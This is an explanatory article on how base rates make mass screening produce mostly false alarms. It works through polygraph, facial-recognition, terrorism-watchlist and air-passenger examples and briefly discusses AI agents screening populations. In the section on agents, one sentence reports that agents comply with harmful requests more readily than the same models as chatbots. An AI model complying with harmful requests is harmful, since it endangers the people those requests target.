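# How small error rates compound when AI agents screen entire populations

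## How screening a whole population produces false alarms

Mass screening means checking every member of a population for some property, whether or not anyone has reason to suspect they have it. Health services screen for cancer, banks screen card payments for fraud, and police forces compare faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Conventional software and human clerks have done most of this work. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now read case files too, so an organisation that could never have paid people to read a million of them can have a model read them all.

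The property being screened for is usually rare, so a check that errs on very few people can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. This follows from arithmetic and applies to blood tests, lie detectors and language models alike.

### A million people and a hundred targets

Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000,000 are committing a certain kind of fraud. The base rate, which is the share of the screened population that has the property, is 0.01%. A screening system checks every file and flags the people it classes as fraudsters. If it flags 99 of the 100 real fraudsters, its sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is 99%. The one fraudster it misses is a false negative.

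Suppose also that the system flags 1% of the honest people. This is its false-positive rate, the share of people without the property whom it flags. There are 999,900 honest people, so the system flags 9,999 of them.

The system has therefore flagged 10,098 people, and 99 of them are fraudsters. The share of flagged people who really have the property is the precision (doctors say positive predictive value), and here it is 99 divided by 10,098, or about 1%. Lowering the false-positive rate helps, though it has to fall a long way:

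| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99 | about 10 | 91% |

At 0.01% the system wrongly flags only one honest person in ten thousand, and a flag is still no better than a coin toss.

People tend to greatly overestimate the chance that an alarm is real, because they focus on the test's accuracy and forget how few targets there are. Psychologists and statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same numbers to a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson, a computer scientist,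 admitted being surprised too.

### Bayes' rule

The counting works for any numbers. Write π for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and q for the false-positive rate. In a population of n people there are nπ targets, of whom the system flags nπs, and n(1 − π) others, of whom it flags n(1 − π)q. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags, and n cancels out:

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q)

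This is Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. A second way of writing it uses odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds that a flagged person is a target = (s / q) × (π / (1 − π))

The last factor is the odds before the check, which depend only on how rare the target is. The check itself contributes only the factor s/q, the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the system flags a target as a non-target. In the example, the odds before the check are 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio is 99, so the odds after a flag are 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101. The flag is strong evidence, but the starting odds were so low that it is still probably a false alarm.

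When the target is rare, about half the flags are wrong if the false-positive rate equals the base rate times the sensitivity. Correct and wrong flags are equal in number when πs = (1 − π)q, and for a rare target 1 − π is almost 1, so q ≈ πs. If sensitivity is close to 1, someone looking for one person in 10,000 needs a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000 for even half the flags to be correct, and someone looking for one in a million needs a rate of about one in a million.

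*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) uses the odds formula to calculate the minimum likelihood ratio a classifier needs. At a base rate of 1%, a system needs a ratio of 99 for half its flags to be right, and 891 for nine in ten. The paper examines the scoring tools that American courts use to judge whether a defendant will commit violence before trial. Rates of re-arrest for violence run from 2% to 5% in most places. At 3%, a tool would need a ratio of about 32 for half its flags to be right, and published evidence puts existing tools between 2 and 6. Those tools are simple point scores, so their ratios are weak evidence about language models, but the required ratios apply to any method, including human judgment. Rescaling the scores so that a stated risk of 10% really means 10% does not help, because it leaves everyone in the same order and the system separates targets from the rest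 no better than before.

The formula also shows that lowering the false-positive rate can improve a system more than raising its sensitivity. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so a system that already catches half its targets can at most double the odds that an alarm is right by catching the rest. The false-positive rate has no such limit and can fall by a factor of a thousand. Axelsson illustrated this with an imagined computer network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If one in 100,000 harmless records sets off a false alarm, a detector that catches every intrusive record is right in about two-thirds of its alarms. A detector that catches only 70% of them does nearly as well, at 58%. If the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, even the detector that catches everything is right only about 2% of the time. Axelsson expected that the person responsible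 for security would have started ignoring the alarms by then.

### Moving the threshold

Most screening systems give each case a score rather than a plain yes or no, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system flags the case. With a higher threshold, the system flags fewer innocent people but misses more targets.

The standard illustration comes from a review of lie detectors. The US Department of Energy was giving polygraph tests, which record heart rate and other bodily reactions during questioning, to employees of its laboratories in the hope of finding spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a study from the US National Academies, worked out what to expect among 10,000 employees of whom 10 are spies:

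| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the low threshold, the laboratories catch most of the spies but also suspect about one loyal employee in six. Switching to the high threshold leaves few loyal employees under suspicion, but the laboratories then miss eight spies out of ten, and 39 of the 41 people who fail are still innocent. The switch raises the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a spy is to fail than a loyal employee, from 5 to about 51. With one spy per thousand employees, the ratio would have to reach 999 before half the people who fail were spies.

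These figures are better than the council expected from real polygraph screening. They are based on an assumed accuracy index of 0.90, which means roughly a 90% chance that a randomly chosen spy scores as more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee. The council also warned against taking the exact numbers literally, because they depend on a simple model of how scores are distributed. A polygraph's error rates are no guide to a language model's, but the same trade-off applies to both. At a given level of accuracy, reducing one kind of error means accepting more of the other, so reducing both requires a more accurate test.

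Changing who takes the test makes a bigger difference than either. The National Research Council compared two uses of the same polygraph, a somewhat weaker one set to catch half of all liars. Among criminal suspects whom the police already have grounds to think 50% likely to be guilty, 81% of those who fail are lying, compared with 0.4% among employees of whom one in 1,000 is a spy. According to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, doctors rely on the same effect when they test patients with symptoms. A rash and a high fever put a patient in a group where the disease is much more common, so a positive result is more likely to be correct. A tool's good record in investigations, where somebody has already narrowed the field, is therefore weak evidence that it is fit for screening everybody.

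A threshold can also look far stricter than it is. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagined a system that watches 1,000 indicators per person, such as places visited or payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one, and the system flags anyone with 15 or more matches. Any 15 of the 1,000 will do, and the average innocent person already matches five, so reaching the threshold is far easier than matching 15 indicators chosen in advance, which would be almost impossible. The false-positive rate is 0.0226%, or about 226 people in a city of a million. If the operator doubles the indicators to 2,000 and keeps the threshold at 15, the average innocent person matches ten, and by the same formula the system flags about 8% of the city, more than 80,000 people. Real indicators tend to come in clusters, which raises the false-positive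 rate further because a person who matches one by chance is then likely to match others in its cluster.

The wrong flags are also spread unevenly. In another of Pollanen's examples, two neighbourhoods have 100,000 innocent residents each, but residents of one are four times as likely to match any given indicator because the authorities watch them more closely. With the same threshold for both, the system flags about 32,300 people in the more closely watched neighbourhood and 1,400 in the other.

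### What "99% accurate" can mean

A test's error rate depends on which group of people it is measured over. At its high threshold, the polygraph makes 47 errors in screening 10,000 people, an error rate of 0.47%. It wrongly flags 39 of the 9,990 innocent people, or 0.39%. But those 39 make up 95% of the 41 people it flags. An agency could therefore truthfully advertise the test as more than 99.5% accurate, even though nearly everyone who fails it is innocent.

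Accuracy per person scanned is the least informative of these numbers when targets are rare. A lie detector that passed everyone without measuring anything would classify 9,990 of the 10,000 employees correctly but catch none of the 10 spies. Its 99.9% accuracy would be higher than the real test's at its high threshold. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that a model can reach 99% accuracy in this way while detecting none of the cases it was built to find.

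At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, police software scanned the faces of about 170,000 football fans and flagged 2,470 as possible matches for people of interest, according to Scientific American. Of those flags, 2,297 (93%) were wrong, though they amounted to only about 1.4% of the faces scanned.

Sometimes nobody outside a programme can tell what its reported accuracy measures. In 2012 the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted an essay about FAST, an American project for picking out would-be terrorists at airports. The system had reportedly achieved "70 percent accuracy" in a field test. It may have correctly classified 70% of all the people it observed, in which case the false alarms would have been overwhelming. Or the figure may have been the system's sensitivity, which doesn't measure false alarms.

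Precision measured in a test can be misleading because it depends on the proportion of targets in the group tested. Developers often test a classifier on a balanced set, half targets and half not. On such a set, the fraud detector with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 99%, but its precision falls to 1% when it screens the population of a million. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate carry over more reliably from one population to another, provided that the targets and the innocent people in the test resemble those outside it.

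All of these figures also require a ground truth, an independent finding to check each of the system's decisions against. An investigation may provide one for the people the system flagged, but usually nobody investigates the people it passed, so the sensitivity is unknown. The National Research Council found that field studies of the polygraph often had no clear, independent determination of who had lied, which it considered one reason the studies probably overstated the test's accuracy.

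### Where screening works anyway

Screening can still be useful. In the essay *Data Mining for Terrorists* (2006), Schneier called credit-card fraud detection a success and explained why. About 1% of American cards were stolen and misused each year, a base rate a hundred times that of the fraudsters in the example above. Card thieves also tend to behave alike, and a false alarm meant only a call from the bank that took the customer a few minutes. A precision too low for arrests is good enough for phone calls, so a system can't be judged by its precision without knowing what happens to the people it flags.

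When doctors screen for a rare condition, the National Research Council noted, either the test is far more accurate than a polygraph or a better one is available for those who test positive. A second-stage check, meaning any test or human review between the flag and the action, can make up for a poor first stage because it examines a much smaller group in which targets are much more common. In the example population, it would start from 99 fraudsters among 10,098 people instead of 100 among a million. It helps less if it gets the same people wrong as the first check did. The council knew of no such follow-up test for the polygraph. It advised that if the laboratories used the polygraph at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee.

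### Agents, and how their errors mount up

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents as systems that use tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface to pursue goals, often ones a user has stated in ordinary language. An agent is a language model that takes many steps by itself. One that screens benefit claims might look up an address, search for a person's name, compare two databases and then email the claimant. Figures for a model that only answers questions may not apply when the same model works as an agent. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do as chatbots.

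Unlike a polygraph or a face-matching program, a language model sometimes presents a false statement as fact. The US standards agency NIST calls this confabulation, and most people call it hallucination. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) attributes it to the way models produce text by following the statistical patterns of their training data, which can yield text that is fluent but wrong. The term also covers output that contradicts the model's input or its own earlier output. A confabulation is not itself a false positive, since a model may invent a detail and still reach the right verdict. But an invented detail can cause a false positive, and it can give the human reviewer a convincing reason to uphold one.

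At a fixed error rate, the number of wrong flags grows in proportion to the number of people checked. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) gives an extreme example from software that sorts web pages by language, where a false-positive rate of 0.01% over 100 billion documents produces 10 million false positives.

False alarms also accumulate when the same person is checked repeatedly, because each check can produce another one. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, found that 8.2% of yearly digital mammograms led to a false recall, and estimated that 56.3% of women screened every year would have at least one false recall within ten years.

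Errors also compound across the steps of a single agent's run, because each step can go wrong and later steps build on earlier ones. An agent that picks the wrong John Smith from a database early on may carry out every remaining step correctly and still accuse the wrong man.

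## Facial recognition against police watchlists

Live facial recognition is a form of mass screening. Police set up cameras in a busy street, and software checks every passing face against a list of people they want to find. British forces scanned 8.6 million faces in a single year, up from 4.7 million the year before, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publishes the alerts and errors from each deployment, so the arithmetic can be done with real counts.

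### From camera to officer

POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, describes the process. A camera films passers-by, and the software converts each face it finds into a template, a set of numbers that represents the face's features. It compares this template with the templates of everyone on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score between 0 and 1. If no score reaches the threshold, the system deletes the image. If one does, officers near the camera receive an alert and decide how to respond.

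The Metropolitan Police sets its similarity threshold at 0.6 or higher, typically 0.64, according to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. The score measures only how alike two pictures are, so a score of 0.64 doesn't mean a 64% chance that they show the same person.

An officer compares the two pictures and may then stop the person and ask who they are. An identity document will usually settle whether the match is correct, so face matches can be checked unusually quickly. When a language model flags a claimant for suspected fraud, checking may take a long investigation. The error rates below therefore don't carry over to language models, though the effect of the base rate does.

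### One error rate, two opposite results

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces. The system produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct and ten were false. That is one false alert for about every 315,000 faces, or a false-positive rate of about 0.0003%. The precision was 99.5%.

The British Transport Police began a facial recognition pilot at London railway stations in 2026. By June they had scanned over 330,000 faces and had one false alert and no correct ones, as the campaign group Big Brother Watch noted in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false alert rate was again about 0.0003%, but this time the precision was zero.

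The difference in precision comes from the number of correct alerts. The Met's cameras correctly matched about one in every 1,500 faces to the watchlist. At that rate, the transport police would have had about 217 correct alerts alongside their single false one, and their precision would also have been above 99%.

Two Met operations are a fairer comparison because they were roughly the same size as the railway pilot. From October 2025 to March 2026, the force ran fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* (2026) reports 470,000 faces, one false alert and 173 arrests. At the end of August 2026, the Met scanned crowds at four sites over the two days of the Notting Hill Carnival. The counts for those sites come from the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026).

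| Deployment | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,067 | 10 | 99.5% |
| Met, Croydon fixed cameras | 470,000 | at least 173 | 1 | at least 99% |
| Met, Carnival 2026 | about 293,000 | 219 or 220 | 1 | over 99% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The choice of watchlist and location probably explains much of the gap. For its pilot, the British Transport Police used only its own custody photographs, left out people wanted by other forces, and focused on serious offences. The Met's lists run to many thousands of people, and it sends its cameras mostly to places it classes as crime hotspots. In Croydon, more than 60% of the people arrested had committed their offences locally, so the cameras were in a place where wanted people were likely to walk past.

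One false alert is too few to estimate a rate precisely. A standard confidence interval for the railway system's true rate runs from one in 59,000 faces to one in 13 million, so its close agreement with the Met's is partly luck. The absence of correct alerts also does not prove that nobody on the list passed through the stations, because the system may have missed them. Later results may differ, because the force has since expanded the trial to the Underground and extended it until November, as Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026) reported.

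Still, at the Met's false-positive rate, half of the alerts would be wrong if the cameras correctly identified only one wanted person in every 315,000 faces. They actually identified wanted people at about 200 times that rate.

Before the pilot, the British Transport Police assured travellers that in the Met's experience "approximately 1 in 230,000 recognitions" was incorrect. That figure is plausible as an error rate per face scanned, but most people would take a recognition to mean an alert, and about one in 208 of the Met's alerts was wrong. The railway pilot produced only one alert up to June, and it was wrong.

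### From Oxford Circus to the 2026 records

The Met's results used to be much worse. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, seven of eight alerts were false. The local news site South West Londoner calculates from deployment records that the "rate of false alerts" fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The Met uses almost the same phrase for its figure of 0.0003%, but it divides false alerts by all faces scanned, while the news site divides them by all alerts. Both figures can therefore be correct even though one is more than a thousand times the other.

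Better software is one likely reason for the improvement. POST cites a 2023 analysis by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which found that accuracy had improved substantially on earlier years.

The Metropolitan Police records for 2026 cover 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October. These deployments scanned about 4.65 million faces and produced 2,878 alerts, 17 of which were confirmed false. That is one confirmed false alert for every 274,000 faces. The threshold was 0.64 throughout, and the watchlist held between about 14,900 and 18,800 people.

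Each passing face is therefore compared with about 18,000 people on an average watchlist, and any of those comparisons could produce a false match. The year's deployments involved more than 80 billion comparisons, and roughly one in five billion led to a confirmed false alert. The rate has to be that low to keep false alerts rare across so many comparisons. If the police made the watchlist ten times as long and kept the same threshold, they should expect around ten times as many false alerts from the same crowd.

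About 1,500 of the 2,878 alerts ended in an arrest. Most of the others were also correct, since an alert counts as correct if the person is on the watchlist. The list includes people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop and then release after finding no breach. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in 2024–25. If only an arrest counts as success, that year's precision drops from 99.5% to 46%. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The Met answers that checking on dangerous offenders is part of the purpose. A lower false-positive rate wouldn't settle this dispute, because it is about what the police should be looking for.

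### Missed targets and repeated faces

These counts don't measure the system's sensitivity, because nobody learns of the wanted people who walk past without triggering an alert. Crowds, poor pictures and partly covered faces make matching harder. POST mentions a finding that error rates rise by up to 9.3% outside test conditions.

Some alerts are never confirmed as true or false. The 2026 records list 49 as "true" but unconfirmed, presumably because officers didn't stop the person, and a dozen or so more have no classification. If all of these were false, precision for the year would still be high, at about 97% instead of 99%, but there would be more than four times as many false alerts as the number confirmed as false.

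The Croydon figures are harder to check. Statewatch's *Police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* pointed out that the Met had not released its full evaluation when it announced the single false alert. The deployment records list only one false alert at North End, in the centre of Croydon, between January and March 2026. That fits the claim, but the records also come from the Met and don't cover the pilot's first three months.

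The number of faces is also an estimate, and it is larger than the number of people. A commuter who passes the cameras on 100 days counts as 100 faces. If each pass carried an independent one-in-315,000 risk, that commuter's chance of at least one false alert would be about one in 3,000. But the risk is unlikely to be spread so evenly. Someone who closely resembles a person on the list may set off the system repeatedly, while most people never will. Because these errors are correlated, scanning the same person a second time does little to correct them.

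### Race, the critics and the court

Eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025). Big Brother Watch called this disturbing. The Met replied that the figure was "based on a very small sample size" and that the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Ten cases are few, but whether chance could explain eight of the ten being black depends on the share of people scanned who were black. If it was half, an unbiased system would produce at least eight black people among ten false matches about one time in 18. If it was 30%, that would happen about one time in 600. The watchlist matters too, because a false match requires a lookalike on the list. A list with many black people on it would produce more false matches among black passers-by even if the software were equally accurate for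 everyone. The count alone can't separate these explanations, but it does show that most of the people falsely matched were black.

Laboratory tests use larger samples, but their results differ. The Met says the National Physical Laboratory found its system balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds it uses, though Biometric Update reports that others dispute the Met's reading of the study. POST describes 2025 tests of a different algorithm, which police use to search photographs after a crime. That algorithm had a higher false-positive rate for black and Asian faces. A finding about one product at one threshold may not hold for another product or threshold.

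The critics' best-known case is Shaun Thompson, a community worker who campaigns against knife crime. In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched him to someone on the watchlist. Officers held him for 30 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents, according to South West Londoner. The Met describes the ten false alerts of the following reporting year as much milder. It says officers didn't stop four of the people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes, and arrested nobody. If so, the officers' check caught four of the ten errors before a stop, and a short conversation cleared up each of the others.

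Thompson and Big Brother Watch took the Met to court, arguing that its use of the cameras breached the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. In April 2026 the High Court ruled for the police. According to the Metropolitan Police, the court found that the force's policy complied with human rights law and contained clear and effective safeguards. Big Brother Watch objects more broadly that, even if the cameras made no errors, they would still check the identities of millions of innocent people who aren't suspected of anything, and that Parliament has never passed a law specifically to govern this.

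### Searching millions of photographs for one face

Police more often start with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, and use facial recognition to search a database for that person. British forces make more than 25,000 such searches a month against over 19 million custody photographs, according to Liberty Investigates.

A live system produces no alert for nearly everyone it scans, but a reverse search typically returns the faces in the database that look most like the suspect. If the culprit isn't in the database, all of them are innocent. Enlarging the database makes it more likely to include the right person, but it also adds closer lookalikes. The same thing could happen to an AI agent told to find which of a million people fits a description, because one record will always fit best, whether or not the right one is there.

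A lawsuit filed in June 2026 shows how such a match can lead to an arrest. The complaint, ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), gives the plaintiff's side, and the courts have yet to test much of it. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. An officer photographed the restaurant's security footage on a computer screen, and the sheriff's office apparently ran the photographs through a system with more than 38 million images, including mugshots and driving-licence photographs. A sergeant reported a "93% match" with Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived over 300 miles away.

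The 93% was a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the suspect. That probability also depends on who else is in the database, whether the real culprit is in it, and what other evidence there is. The other evidence pointed away from him. The restaurant manager had said that the suspect was a regular customer, and Dillon said he had never been to the town. Licence-plate readers had not recorded his vehicles in the county around the date of the crime. The complaint alleges that the detective left the licence-plate result out of his arrest warrant application.

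Police then showed the manager six photographs, and she picked Dillon, saying she was completely sure. Her choice was less independent of the software's match than it appeared, because the software had selected Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the footage, while police had selected the other five for their resemblance to Dillon. He was therefore likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up, even though he was innocent. The resemblance that produced the false match could also mislead the witness, so her identification was a poor check on the software's result.

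Deputies arrested Dillon in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the charge. News4JAX obtained video of the arrest (*Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition*, 2026). The police department already had a written policy that face matches were only leads and that officers had to make their own identification, but according to the complaint, it gave them no concrete instructions for doing so.

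Angela Lipps lost far more time. Police investigating bank fraud in North Dakota ran the picture from a suspect's identity card through Clearview AI, which searches billions of images, many of them from the internet. The tool matched the picture to Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who had never been to North Dakota (A&E, 2026). US Marshals arrested her in July 2025. She spent at least five months in jail, almost four of them in Tennessee before her transfer, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed on Bogus AI* (2026). In March 2026 the police were only beginning to admit what had gone wrong.

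The Dillon complaint lists 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches, and says that more than half involved a photo line-up. We can't calculate an error rate from these cases, because the Florida system alone handles over 8,000 searches a month and the 15 exclude any arrests that never became public. But they show that a rule calling a match "only a lead" offers little protection if investigators next ask someone else whether the faces look alike.

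### When shop staff stop the wrong person

Shops in Britain now run their own watchlists. More than 125 retailers use Facewatch, a live system that compares shoppers' faces with those of people accused of theft or aggression. People on the list may never have been convicted of anything, so even a correct match shows only that the shopper has been accused.

Facewatch says its system is 99.98% accurate and has sent more than 50,000 alerts, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026). If 99.98% of the alerts are correct, about ten of the 50,000 were wrong. If the system is instead right about 99.98% of the faces it scans, it could wrongly flag up to 200 of every million shoppers.

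Neither figure would include Monia Indge's case. On 7 November 2026 staff told her to leave a Sainsbury's supermarket in Bromley, south-east London. Security guards escorted her out, and she learned that she was banned for life. According to Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026), the facial recognition system had flagged someone else, and a member of staff had mistaken Indge for that person. Ten days later Sainsbury's apologised for human error and offered her a £150 voucher.

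Two weeks earlier, staff at another London branch had wrongly told Oleh Sinkevych to leave. Facewatch says that in both cases its software flagged the right person and the human check failed. Sainsbury's gave the same explanation in August, when employees at its East Dulwich store wrongly accused a customer who had scanned his shopping and his loyalty card. Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026) reports that the supermarket requires a trained manager to review every potential match.

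These accounts come from the companies, which have an interest in defending the software. If they are accurate, a correct alert led staff to accuse someone the system had never flagged. The usual calculation for a second-stage check assumes that the reviewer can only confirm or dismiss a flag. In a crowded shop, the reviewer also has to find the flagged person and can accuse the wrong one.

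## Terrorism watchlists and air passenger screening

Terrorism watchlists are subject to two kinds of error. A listing error puts someone on the list, or keeps them there, without good reason. A matching error confuses a traveller with someone else who is on the list. An identity document can usually show whether a face match is correct, but not whether the person belongs on the list. Even software that never confused two people would still flag everyone listed by mistake, and its operators would count each of those flags as correct.

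### The American watchlist

The US government created its terrorist watchlist, officially the Terrorist Screening Dataset, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies nominate people, and the Threat Screening Center, which the FBI administers, accepts or rejects them. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report from Congress's audit office, the government must know or reasonably suspect that a person is, has been, or intends to be engaged in terrorism, which includes preparing or aiding an attack. A criminal conviction requires far stronger evidence. One part of the list has an even lower standard and covers people who are merely connected to a known or suspected terrorist.

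The consequences for a listed person depend on which part of the watchlist they are on. People on the No Fly List can't board any flight to, from or over the United States. Those on the Selectee List go through extra screening at the airport and may have an armed air marshal on their flight. Immigrants on other parts of the watchlist may be refused citizenship.

The US terrorism watchlist grew from 120,000 names in 2003 to almost 2 million twenty years later, according to a Senate committee report covered by NBC News. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* notes that the Threat Screening Center doesn't publish a total, and fewer than 1% of the entries are for US citizens or permanent residents. As with police face watchlists, mistaken matches should grow roughly in proportion to the size of the list, though birth dates, fingerprints and photographs help to distinguish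 people with similar names.

A longer list also has more entries to keep up to date. According to GAO, an entry can be wrong because the original information proves false, an innocent traveller's details end up in a suspect's record, or the person has cut all ties with a suspect since the listing. Staff of the Senate committee told NBC News that some people on the list don't meet the reasonable-suspicion standard. Critics writing in Just Security quote a federal oversight board's finding that the government "prioritizes acquiring new terrorism information over reviewing the existing information". None of these sources gives the share of entries that are wrong.

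Complaints provide the nearest thing to a count. Travellers who think the list has caused them trouble can apply to a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) office for redress. Americans and permanent residents made about 20,000 such applications between December 2021 and September 2023. GAO found that only 289 came from people who were on the watchlist or whom officials had confused with someone on it. In the vast majority of the other cases, the trouble had another cause, such as random selection for a search.

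| Outcome of the 289 applications | People |
|---|---|
| Stayed on the list with no change | 171 |
| Removed from the list | 88 |
| Moved to a less severe part of the list | 9 |
| Had never been on the list (matching error) | 21 |

Of the 268 applicants who were on the list, 97 (36%) were removed from it or moved down. Removals outnumbered matching errors by about four to one. The 36% figure is not an error rate for the whole watchlist, because people with a good case are more likely to apply, nearly everyone on the list is a foreigner outside these figures, and some of the 88 may have been properly listed at first. The review also doesn't prove that the 171 unchanged entries are correct, since the agencies that made them also reviewed them.

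Matching errors are easier to fix than errors in the watchlist itself. Someone who shares a name and birth date with a suspect will tend to trigger the same false match on every trip. Once officials recognise the mistake, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security, can put the traveller on a "Cleared List", and border officers can create a record that overrides the match. A person the government listed because of bad information gets no such relief until someone re-examines that information.

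### Quiet Skies

A watchlist can only find people whom somebody has already named. The TSA's Quiet Skies programme looked for dangerous passengers the agency didn't yet know about, and selected people by patterns in their travel. The TSA began giving the selected passengers extra screening in 2012 and added observation by air marshals in 2018, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Sends Letter to TSA Administrator on Quiet Skies Program*. The Points Guy reported that the marshals' behaviour checklist covered whether a passenger went to the bathroom, touched their face or stared.

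Most people do those things on a flight, so seeing them adds little to the odds that a passenger is dangerous. The DHS inspector general found only one case between fiscal years 2015 and 2019 in which the programme led to a passenger being denied travel. Techdirt's *TSA Oversight Says Agency's Suspicionless Surveillance Program Is Worthless* (2020), a hostile commentary, put the totals at 5,000 people followed and no terrorists stopped. According to DHS OIG (2020), the TSA had set no performance goals or measures that could show whether Quiet Skies worked. The TSA accepted the findings.

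The government ended the Quiet Skies programme in June 2025. The Department of Homeland Security, led by Kristi Noem, said the programme had never stopped a terrorist attack, cost $200 million a year and had been used to target political opponents and benefit allies, according to The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program*. The House Oversight Committee (2025) said the department's evidence confirmed the committee's concerns about politicisation. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said Noem was lying about this (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics*, 2025).

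The lack of any foiled attack is only weak evidence against the selection rules. Suppose one passenger in ten million is planning an attack, and the rules are good enough to select such a passenger a thousand times as often as anyone else. Only one in 10,000 of the people selected would be an attacker, and marshals who followed 5,000 of them would more likely than not find none. Either excellent or useless rules could therefore produce this record. In both cases, marshals would spend nearly all their time watching innocent people, and the $200 million has to be judged against that.

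### German air passengers in 2025

European countries screen air passengers using passenger name records, the booking data airlines hold on each traveller. The EU adopted a directive on these records in 2016 to help prevent and prosecute terrorism and serious crime. Germany's system compares the records with police databases and with "patterns" meant to pick out suspicious travel by people the police may not be looking for. Staff at a passenger data centre in the federal criminal police office check every automatic hit before passing it on.

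The Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), a government answer to questions from members of parliament, gives the counts for each stage of screening. Its passenger total counts frequent flyers more than once.

| Stage | Number in 2025 | Share of automatic hits |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers processed | 176,893,553 | |
| Automatic hits | 247,042 | 100% |
| Hits confirmed by staff and passed on | 100,406 | 41% |
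| Wanted person found and action taken | 12,819 | 5.2% |
| Arrests | 1,556 | 0.6% |

The software flagged about one passenger in 716. Staff confirmed 41% of these hits, which is the software's precision if their decisions are treated as correct. The 146,636 hits they dismissed amount to a false-positive rate of about 0.08%, or one passenger in 1,200.

Precision after the staff check is harder to work out. Police or customs officers found the right person and took action in 12,819 cases, only 13% of the cases staff passed on. But 76,204 of those referrals concerned searches for objects, a category that can include missing passports, and the government has never evaluated their outcomes. Excluding these leaves about 24,200 referrals, of which 53% led to action. The other 47% weren't all errors. The members of parliament who asked the questions pointed out that some people book a flight and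 never take it, so officers waiting at the gate don't find them.

The 12,819 cases involved people sought for different reasons. The largest group, 5,408, were people whom the police wanted to check openly. In another 2,848 cases, an authority only wanted to find out where someone was staying. The government has no more detailed breakdown, so it is unclear how many cases were related to terrorism. A case counts as "correct" if the passenger was the person the authorities were looking for, whether or not that person was guilty of anything.

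Nearly all the hits came from databases. Patterns produced only 4,615, about one for every 38,000 passengers, and the answer doesn't include how many of those the staff confirmed. The table of actions covers only people already subject to a police notice, so the precision of the patterns is unknown. Pattern matching is the part of the system closest to what an AI agent would do if told to look for suspicious travellers.

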